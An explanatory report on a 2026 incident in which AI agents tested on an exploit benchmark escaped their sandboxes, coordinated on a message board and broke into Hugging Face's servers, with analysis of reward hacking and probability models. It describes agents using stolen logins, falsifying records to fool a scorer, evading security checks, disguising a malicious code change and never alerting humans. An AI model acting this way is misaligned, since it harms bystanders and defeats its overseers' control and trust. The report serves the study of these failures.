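# Why AI agents built to find exploits go past their bounds, and whether that is rogue behaviour

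## What exploit-seeking is and why people disagree about it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents in the attack at about 700 and concluded that the main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's grading program worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer headlined an early report *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and people have since argued over whether the agents disobeyed, went rogue, or did what OpenAI had built them to do.

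Exploit-seeking means searching for exploits in whatever stands between an agent and its goal, including systems that nobody assigned to it as a target. The term leaves open whether the behaviour is rogue. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Everyday examples include booking flights and writing software (The Indian Express, 2026). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its designers did not intend, and an exploit is a working way of using that flaw.

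A locksmith can illustrate the remaining terms. A manufacturer hires her to test one door in a closed workshop. A card behind the door has a number on it, and a clerk pays her if she comes back with the right number. A worn pin in the lock would be a vulnerability, and a particular pick, turned in a way that opens the door every time, would be an exploit. The workshop is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent can run programs without touching the outside world. The clerk is the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task. Her contract sets the scope, meaning the systems and methods that the people who set the task have authorised. Here, the scope is this door, opened through its lock. Everything else is out of bounds, whether or not anybody told her where the scope ends. She has a narrow goal if her fee depends only on the number. If she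 leaves metal filings on the floor, they are a side effect, meaning a change that is neither her goal nor a means to it.

ExploitGym, the set of tasks in OpenAI's test, is set up in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag", which corresponds to the number on the card.

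Now suppose the lock is too good. After working at it for hours, the locksmith notices that the workshop's own door has a much weaker lock. She lets herself out and breaks into a shop down the road because its files might show how the clerk checks the numbers. The manufacturer hired her to get through locks, and she uses the same skill to get out of the workshop and into the shop.

### The three parts of the behaviour

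The shop is in danger only when the agent keeps searching after it fails, its goal measures only one result, and that goal leaves out a boundary the agent is supposed to respect. These conditions are all common, but none is harmful without the other two.

Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that models able to work for long periods are crucial for complex tasks. It also found that the models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that they could be more likely to take part in the intrusion when the task was harder or they reasoned for longer. But an agent that tries every method it is allowed to use and still fails has harmed nobody, and its attempts can teach the software's developers a good deal about its security.

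A narrow goal is just as ordinary. A locksmith who cares only about her fee, but leaves after trying two picks, is a poor tester and no threat to the other houses on the street. Even a narrow goal joined to a very strong search can be safe, as long as the agent has nowhere else to go. This was true of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 37th move in the second game, which broke so many conventions that some players suspected a mistake by the operator. AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning, and its search went further than centuries of human play had gone, but it could only place stones on a board. The rules of Go enforced that limit, so nobody had to write it into the goal.

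Almost every contract has a boundary that the goal does not contain. No manufacturer lists every shop in the neighbourhood and forbids the locksmith to enter them. The omission does no harm if she considers a broken shop door bad in itself, because she will then stay out of the shops without a rule against entering them.

Let G(p) be 1 if a plan p earns a pass and 0 if it does not, let H(p) be the harm the plan does to anything else, and let S be the set of plans within the scope. An agent with a narrow goal looks for any plan with G(p) = 1. If it finds one in S first, nobody notices that its goal left out H. If S contains no such plan, because the task is too hard or was made impossible by mistake, then every plan that passes is out of bounds, and a longer search can only raise the chance of reaching one. The designer could remove the problem either by admitting only plans in S or by subtracting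 from G(p) a multiple of H(p) large enough that a break-in scores worse than a harmless failure. This is an idealisation, because a language model does not work out G for each plan in turn, and much of the dispute is about what its training put in place of G.

Telling the agents where the scope ended was not enough to keep them within it in July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were clearly instructed to use only one specific vulnerability and told that any other approach would fail. They discussed this rule extensively and put enormous effort into getting round it. In the locksmith's case, the equivalent is a notice on the workshop wall saying that she will get no fee for a number she obtains in any other way. If she cares about the rule itself, she stops there. If she cares only about the fee, she treats the notice as information about the clerk and looks for a way to get past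 the clerk too. An agent can therefore be told plainly about a boundary and still pursue a goal that does not include it.

OpenAI quotes some agents that came across the plans for the attack, called them unethical in their written reasoning and declined to take part. Any explanation of the behaviour has to allow for these refusals.

### Side effects, reward hacking and specification gaming

Most of these ideas are older than the agents. The usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to discuss accidents with AI systems without relying on superintelligence scenarios. They listed five research problems, two of which arise when a designer gives the system the wrong objective.

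Negative side effects come from what an objective leaves out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot whose task is to move a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything that the robot might damage. The paper argues that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent might then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

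Reward hacking happens when the objective, as the designer wrote it, has an easy solution that satisfies it formally but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. The robot with the vase does move the box, whereas the robot that disables its camera has not cleaned anything. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still treated the two problems as separate eight years later.

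Amodei and colleagues also suggested that the designer of the box-moving robot should have asked it to perform the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", or to perform it while avoiding side effects as far as possible. These requests repair different parts of the behaviour, since the first adds the missing boundary and the second widens the narrow goal to include a general aversion to side effects.

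Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind later gathered examples under the name specification gaming, which most writers use for the same thing as reward hacking. The Indian Express summarises their observation as systems technically satisfying a goal while violating its spirit. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues, adds 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Such collections cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because people send in the cases that surprised them. Dharna and colleagues usefully distinguish systems that game a training signal from those that break the intended constraints of their environment and do things their developers had thought impossible. They also argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. If they are right, removing the search that finds exploits would also remove some of the search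 that finds discoveries.

Exploit-seeking overlaps with both of the 2016 problems but is not the same as either. It resembles a side effect in that nothing in the task gave weight to what happened to Hugging Face. But the agents sought the break-in as a means, so it was not itself a side effect. An outage a week earlier is a better example of one. OpenAI reports that on July 4 heavy agent activity brought down an internal service from which agents installed software. There is no sign that any agent had a use for the outage. Preventing a side effect may take only a small change, such as a slightly different path for a robot that would otherwise break a vase, but an agent that needs the break-in for its plan has to give up the plan.

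The overlap with reward hacking is larger. The agents were trying to obtain a pass they had not earned, and OpenAI calls attempts to cheat on the tasks a primary driver of the incident. But either can occur without the other. A chatbot that gives long or flattering answers because its raters prefer them is hacking its reward without exploiting a vulnerability in any computer. Conversely, the technical report describes a training run of May 8 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access to open them. It tried, without success, to force a connection through one of the few tools it had. The attempt was clearly out of bounds, but if it had worked, the agent could have fetched the documents and filled in the spreadsheet honestly, and the score would have measured roughly what OpenAI intended.

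A recent survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, helps to place the July case. It starts from the gap between the true objective and the proxy that training rewards in its stead, and sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits:

- surface features that happen to score well, such as length or politeness;
- shortcuts in the work itself, such as invented reasoning that leads to a correct answer;
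- weaknesses of the judge or scorer;
- the environment, meaning tools, logs, tests and whatever else the oversight depends on.

Exploit-seeking belongs mostly to the last level, though the attempts to deceive the scorer partly belong to the one before it. The harm to Hugging Face, which made this incident news, doesn't fit comfortably in either. The levels are based on which part of the training or testing apparatus a model exploits, but Hugging Face was a bystander whose servers were not among the agents' tools and had no role in overseeing the test.

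### Four explanations

Some of the disagreement is about the word "rogue", so people could agree on every event of July and still disagree about whether the models went rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, rejects it because, he says, the models "didn’t develop their own agenda". Haggstrom quotes and disputes this remark in *Going rogue*. Samuel Hammond, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

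Even if people agreed on a definition of exploit-seeking, they would still disagree about its causes. This is partly because "the goal" can mean the text of the task, the result the scorer checks, or whatever the agent learned to pursue in training, and people who call the goal faulty often mean different things by it. People offer four explanations, and a person can hold more than one.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks a capable system pursued an incomplete goal. He told Scientific American that it "was asked to do something, and it did it". OpenAI points to reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. It found that some out-of-bounds probing had earned reward during this training and that such probing became more frequent. Haggstrom sees an early form of loss of control, because an AI that relentlessly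 and competently pursues the goal it was given can be as dangerous as one that invents a sinister goal of its own. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, holds the company responsible, and argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident.

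## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

### What ExploitGym asks of an agent

An attacker who finds a flaw that crashes a program still has to turn the crash into control over the machine, which is hard even for experienced security researchers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing how well AI agents can do this. It has 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities: 520 from open-source programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 from the part of Chromium-based browsers that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

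For each task the agent receives the source code, an input that triggers the flaw and a description of what goes wrong. It then attacks a running copy of the program on a separate machine, where no legitimate command can reach the flag. With two hours for each task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, the most in the paper, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120.

To pass, an agent must do more than return the flag. It might find an easier flaw in the same program or copy a published exploit, and its success would then be weak evidence of its skill with the assigned vulnerability. Wang and colleagues therefore added a judge to the scorer, a second AI agent that reads the full record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

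OpenAI's instructions followed the same design, limiting the agents to one specified vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues summarise these instructions without reproducing them, and their summary mentions no ban on touching other computers. One agent did reason that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", but it may have inferred this from the nature of the task. Whether or not the prompts contained such a ban, an agent that broke into Hugging Face to find another way of passing was working around the rule about which vulnerability to use. Nobody has published the exact wording, so it is unclear whether the agent also broke an explicit order to leave other systems alone.

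OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the test without classifiers, the filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with the filters on.

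### From July 7 to July 13

OpenAI had paused some of its tests after the July 4 outage. It restarted them on July 7 with a fresh copy of the service that agents use to install software, and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Many ran for several days. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all shared the installation service.

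By the evening of July 8 (all times are UTC, and many were reconstructed by Wijk and colleagues), a number of agents were looking for another way to pass. Most of them had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's creators estimate make up 30–40% of the benchmark. One agent had to exploit a flaw that affected only data the program then discarded, so an attacker could gain nothing from it. The agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared service, and it left a message there asking for ideas.

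Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had started a smaller message board a few hours earlier, and OpenAI traces similar boards back to training runs in May.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. As Wijk and colleagues understand the set-up, OpenAI had left the judge out of its version of the test, so submitting a correct flag would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to go through their records. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag in an illegitimate way. Even if such an agent later staged a convincing attack, they thought, the judge would find that it had already seen the flag and fail it.

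On the morning of July 9, another agent joined the board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and over the following days the newcomer directed hundreds of agents in projects to make the scorer accept passes they had not earned. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

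The same morning, agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using to run a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Modal's own platform stayed intact. The sandbox gave the agents easier access to the internet and later served as a base for the attack.

The agents were first interested in Hugging Face as a source of information. The board's founder had noticed that the site hosted records of another company's model attempting CyberGym tasks, many of which also appear in ExploitGym. The owner of the records approved access by hand, so the founder asked whether any agent had a Hugging Face login. On July 10, one agent found working logins that users had left exposed on the internet, 14 of them by OpenAI's count, and posted them for the others. The agents spent the rest of that day requesting access to private datasets. A few owners approved, others did not reply, and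 Hugging Face turned some of the agents away as bots.

Early on July 11, the agent that had found the logins discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files. After another agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds dropped their other projects, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Around 16:00, one agent ran its own commands on a production server, one of the machines Hugging Face uses to serve customers. By then, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack, and coordinators were assigning agents to separate parts of it.

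According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and had full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, read parts of private datasets and copied a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but it never became part of the product. At least one other company, which OpenAI does not name, had a customer's account misused for storage.

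At about 01:30 on July 12 a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. On July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some noticed that their logins had stopped working, and one posted a notice on the board so that the others would not waste time trying them.

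Until then, the agents had found no general way past the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about activity on its internal systems.

### How the investigators worked

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

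The coverage of these records is good, though it was poor at first. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for more, and in the final set they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They also found the likely sender of six of the other seven.

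The investigators had less freedom to choose their questions. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or what they did inside OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators could not run the internal research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could only read records of what it had done, not test what it would do under, say, stricter instructions.

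OpenAI could also redact the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment, but accepted credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. They also say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

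The most serious limit is that people read only a small part of the evidence. A single transcript often runs to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one case they overlooked a large amount of data, and in another they reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of the agents lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

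These problems affect some findings more than others. A person can use records kept by OpenAI and Hugging Face to check when an agent posted a message or whether a server ran a command. Explaining why an agent joined the attack requires interpretation, for which the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents knew

The agents often wrote that their own actions, or those of other agents, were unintended. Wijk and colleagues looked for this in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The samples are too small to establish how many of the 700 agents understood that it was not, but they make it hard to explain the attack as a misreading of the assignment.

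Knowing the limit rarely stopped the agents. One acknowledged that an attack on outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason amounts to permission. An impossible task is a reason to report back to whoever assigned it, and other agents' attacks didn't authorize this one to join them.

There were exceptions. One agent recognised that another had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. Wijk and colleagues describe this as a single case and do not say how often agents refused. Another agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It judged the ethical risk huge and left the servers running, but kept using its stolen login.

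In a third case, an agent found that the sandbox it had broken into also held the login for an email account. It considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite request for access. It then considered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed. Both were using a computer they had no right to use, and the agent that vetoed the plan had itself found the exposed logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

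There are two ways to read the email case. The agents may have had some sense of limits that covered deceiving a person but rarely covered breaking into a machine. Or the veto may have worked because it came from the board, whose members had grown used to obeying one another's instructions to hold or stop. The chains of thought support both readings to some extent. The agent that asked had doubts before anyone objected, but it left the decision to its peers rather than a human.

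### What they wanted from Hugging Face

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs in a private dataset | 89 |
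| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also classified each agent by its main reason. For about 60% this was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% to find solutions or the records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

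OpenAI instead emphasises the agents' search for answers. It says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their tasks. The report also mentions attempts to fool the scorer, but treats them as accompanying that search. The difference matters to the later argument about rogue behaviour because stealing answers is a more familiar kind of cheating than breaking into a system to learn how to make a false solution pass.

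The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents had been able to produce any flag since the first night, so they had no need to steal one. Many were also already confident that their task was impossible, in which case Hugging Face could not have held a proper solution to it. The agents saw the judge as the remaining obstacle.

But the two accounts overlap. Given the figures of 97 and 89, at least 86 of the 100 agents showed both kinds of interest. The same file could satisfy both, since a record of somebody else's run might contain a working method and also show how the scorer had treated it. An agent whose task was merely difficult could have used the method. Wijk and colleagues consider the two main motives hard to separate in many cases.

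Many agents had no definite plan. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even the failed attempts of earlier agents might contain new ideas, and that it had budget to spare for helping others. The organiser that had arrived on July 9, however, hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the machines that ran the ExploitGym targets, and it sent agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget. If it did lose interest, it was attacking Hugging Face only as a way to reach those machines.

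As the investigators understand it, the judge that the agents feared did not exist. Had the agents known this, they could have submitted their flags on July 9. OpenAI would have had some inflated test scores, and the agents would have lost their main reason for looking at Hugging Face.

### Help at their own expense

Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, but cooperation was pervasive on the board. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and several passed on their notes shortly before their runs ended. One agent noted that its task did not tell the agents to help each other and that this made the board risky, but still thought it might be unfair to keep a useful discovery from the others.

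Learning how the scorer worked, or whether a target program could be replaced, sometimes required an experiment that could ruin an agent's own run, and some agents took that risk. The organiser assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. In an early case, an agent announced an experiment that might shut it down permanently, promised to report back, and never posted again. After about ten minutes, other agents began warning everyone not to repeat the test.

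The recruiters pressed one reluctant volunteer, reminding it that it was already poisoned and so had nothing to lose, while the information it could gather would save hundreds of others. The volunteer noted that the step was irreversible and that it still had budget, but it seems to have agreed. Another agent also hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

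Most of the volunteers that Wijk and colleagues describe believed they could no longer pass, so they gave up less than it might seem. But the agent that had invented one kind of experiment still expected to pass when its own turn came. It weighed the risk to its task against how little the others would learn, and removed the experiment minutes before it submitted.

This behaviour is hard to explain with the simplest version of a narrow goal, in which an agent cares only about its own pass. Such an agent would have no reason to continue once that pass was out of reach, and certainly no reason to work for strangers. The investigators looked for free riders, agents that used the work of others while contributing nothing of general use, and did not notice any. Something besides their own scores must have influenced the agents. It may have been a habit of cooperation from training, since OpenAI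 had trained its models to work together when it gave them a tool for doing so. Or the agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the question.

### Deception and silence

Many agents looked for ways to make the record of a run look legitimate to the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, all in small and obvious tests. In the cases that the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning for this was always about the automated scorer, never a human reader. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records, but this is not clear from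 either report.

The agents also reasoned very often about avoiding automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. They seem to have done this whenever a check stood in the way of their next action, and the investigators saw no larger plan to hide the operation.

Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak by comparison. The clearest examples targeted Hugging Face or its users. One agent gave its malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding title and description. Another had several stolen logins and picked one whose account looked well established, because a dataset's owner would be more likely to approve a request from it.

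The search for deception depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its analysis of the malicious change shows that it could understate deception. The analysis agent that first summarised the episode did not make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent under review had the board's approval. Wijk and colleagues therefore do not rule out stronger cases. The chains of thought are evidence against a large hidden effort, because the agents wrote out their plans for cheating in plain terms, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to disguise its reasoning from the scorer.

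Yet none of them told anyone at OpenAI. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. One agent came across exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person from inside the sandbox and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including an agent that had found a private key in the logs and called on the other agents for urgent containment.

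## The view that a strong search met an incomplete goal

Alan Woodward's explanation of the July events does not require the models to have had any aim of their own. He told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically." He did not think it had invented a wholly new method of hacking, but he was struck that it could combine several vulnerabilities and keep pursuing its objective into a live system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covered the agents' use of a Modal customer's sandbox, drew a similar lesson about how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them.

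Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, puts the view more strongly and compares the agents to a satnav. A driver hurrying to the airport knows, without needing a rule, that a playground is not a road. A route planner that minimises only travel time may send the car through a park because that route solves the problem it was given, not out of hostility.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument a general form in 2014. When a system controls n quantities but its objective depends on only k of them, an optimiser will often push the other n − k to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may find the result very bad. The objective places no value on an omitted quantity, so if changing it helps to improve the objective, the optimiser tends to keep changing it until there is no further gain or it reaches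 a physical limit. This need not happen to an omitted quantity that makes no difference to the objective. The security of Hugging Face's servers made no difference to ExploitGym until agents suspected that files on those servers could help them pass.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that a list of requirements is complete, so a designer cannot count on avoiding this problem by writing a complete goal. In one of its examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves pieces of data and returns them on request. The agent delivered a sixfold gain and passed every test of correctness. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program regenerated each value on demand instead of storing it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought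 to require the store to keep what people put into it. They point out that people can often judge a result when they see it without being able to state the rule in advance.

A break-in takes more than an incomplete goal. The agents also needed enough tries, an intended route that failed, too little reason to avoid harm, and a skill that worked outside the assigned target. The calculations below illustrate how these conditions combine, using invented numbers because nobody has published the actual probabilities for OpenAI's agents.

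### Many tries at a small chance

Suppose that one run of an agent has a chance p of finding a way out of its sandbox. If n runs are independent, they all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape, a tester who watches ten runs has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and will probably conclude that the sandbox is secure. The chance of at least one escape rises to about 50% over 700 runs and about 99% over 5,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single escape can be enough to cause harm.

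The July runs were not independent, however. The agents ran on very few models and attacked the same systems, so when one failed, the others were likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sandbox contains any flaw this model can find, and that if it does, each run finds it with a chance of 0.01. The average chance per run is still 0.001, but 700 runs produce an escape only 10% of the time, and so do 5,000, because most of the uncertainty is about whether such a flaw exists, and more runs don't change that.

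Sharing has the opposite effect. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries and an agent has a 1% chance of making each. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and the chance that at least one of 700 such agents does so is below 0.1%. If all 700 try each stage and share their discoveries for the others to build on, the group has a more than 99% chance of completing the attack. The intrusion resembled the case with sharing, because the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers was not the one that first ran commands there. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have missed, though they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

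The formula also concerns one particular flaw, but when a defender repairs flaws, the attacker has to look for new ones. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much harder that is. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To model more machines, they rescaled the recorded times, assuming that twice as many machines would generate twice as many inputs per minute.

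On that assumption, doubling the machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in a fixed period requires exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug. In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with 100 times as many machines as that, or 250 million, would find at most five more.

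This should favour a defender who keeps repairing flaws, but the events of July are less encouraging. After the July 4 outage, OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given agents control of the installation service. According to OpenAI's report, the tests resumed on July 7, and agents began exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service on July 8. One repair is too few to test a statistical law. Agents also search differently from fuzzers, because they can read source code and work out where a mistake is likely.

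The quality of the search affects how much extra time helps. When Wang and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's models six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Claude Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. For Opus 4.6, p had fallen to nearly zero on the remaining tasks, so a longer run added very little.

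*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a whole incident. It treats the incident as a chain of five events, from choosing a forbidden shortcut to escaping detection, and multiplies their probabilities. In 100,000 simulated runs with weak controls, about 2.5% ended in harm to an outsider, and the agent's capability correlated most strongly with that outcome. But Ozer and colleagues assumed the inputs, as they make clear, and put capability into the equations for four of the five stages, so the correlation is not independent evidence that capability drives such incidents. The runs are also separate from one another, so the simulation has no equivalent of the message board.

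### When the intended route closes

An agent that can solve its task in the intended way usually stops searching before it finds anything else. Let p now be the chance, at each step of the search, of succeeding by the intended route, and let q be the chance of succeeding by a route that is out of bounds. The search ends at the first success. If both chances are small, the share of successes that are out of bounds is about

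q / (p + q).

The table keeps q at 0.0001 and changes only p. Its last column assumes that the agent has a budget of 10,000 steps.

| Chance p of intended success per step | Share of successes that are out of bounds | Chance of an out-of-bounds success within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 63% |

The agent is the same in every row, and it is no more inclined to leave its bounds on an impossible task than on an easy one, but an easy task rarely gives it the opportunity. A tester who used only easy tasks would see it go out of bounds about once in a hundred successes and could not tell how it would behave when the intended route was closed.

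Something like this happens within ExploitGym itself. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a vulnerability other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them through an unassigned vulnerability. Usually the agent had been studying the assigned vulnerability and came across a more powerful one nearby. In rarer cases it concluded that the assigned vulnerability was unexploitable and looked for a new way in, as an agent in the table's last row would. All these agents still attacked the program they were assigned, which is much milder than attacking another company.

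The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models go out of bounds more often, as they should if the strength of the search were the whole explanation. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, a timeline published on Substack, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no correlation between cheating and capability in its own tests, and attributed the behaviour to alignment training. In ExploitGym, the share of flags that came from the wrong vulnerability was 17% for GPT-5.4 and 43% for the stronger GPT-5.5, but 64% for GLM-5.1, which captured only 11 flags. These results are consistent with the formula, because greater skill can raise both p and q, and the share depends on their ratio. But they weaken the idea that a stronger search is enough to explain which models cheat.

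The formula also leaves out a third possibility, that the agent gives up. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended a task early after judging the flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and captured 9 flags, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and captured 36. If s is the chance of giving up at each step, the share of runs that end in an out-of-bounds success becomes q / (p + q + s). On an impossible task, where p is 0, if q is 0.0001, an s of 0.001 reduces that share from 100% to 9%.

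OpenAI's agents in July were at the other extreme, with s close to zero. An agent whose only goal is to pass has no reason to stop while it has budget left and some approach still seems possible.

### A harm that costs nothing

So far the agent has taken the first option that succeeded. An agent that compares its options before acting also needs a way to weigh harm against the chance of passing.

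Suppose an agent can choose between a break-in, which has a 5% chance of earning a pass and does 100 units of harm, and a harmless method with a 2% chance. If a pass is worth 1 and the agent gives each unit of harm a weight of c, the break-in is worth 0.05 − 100c and the harmless method is worth 0.02. The agent therefore prefers the break-in if c is less than 0.0003.

When c is zero, the size of the harm does not affect the agent's choice. The agent would choose the break-in even if it raised the chance of a pass only from 2% to 2.001%. This is why Russell's optimiser pushes an omitted quantity so far for so small a gain. The agent would not seek out harm for its own sake, and it would be indifferent between the two methods if they had the same chance of success. Trent's satnav likewise takes the road whenever it is quicker.

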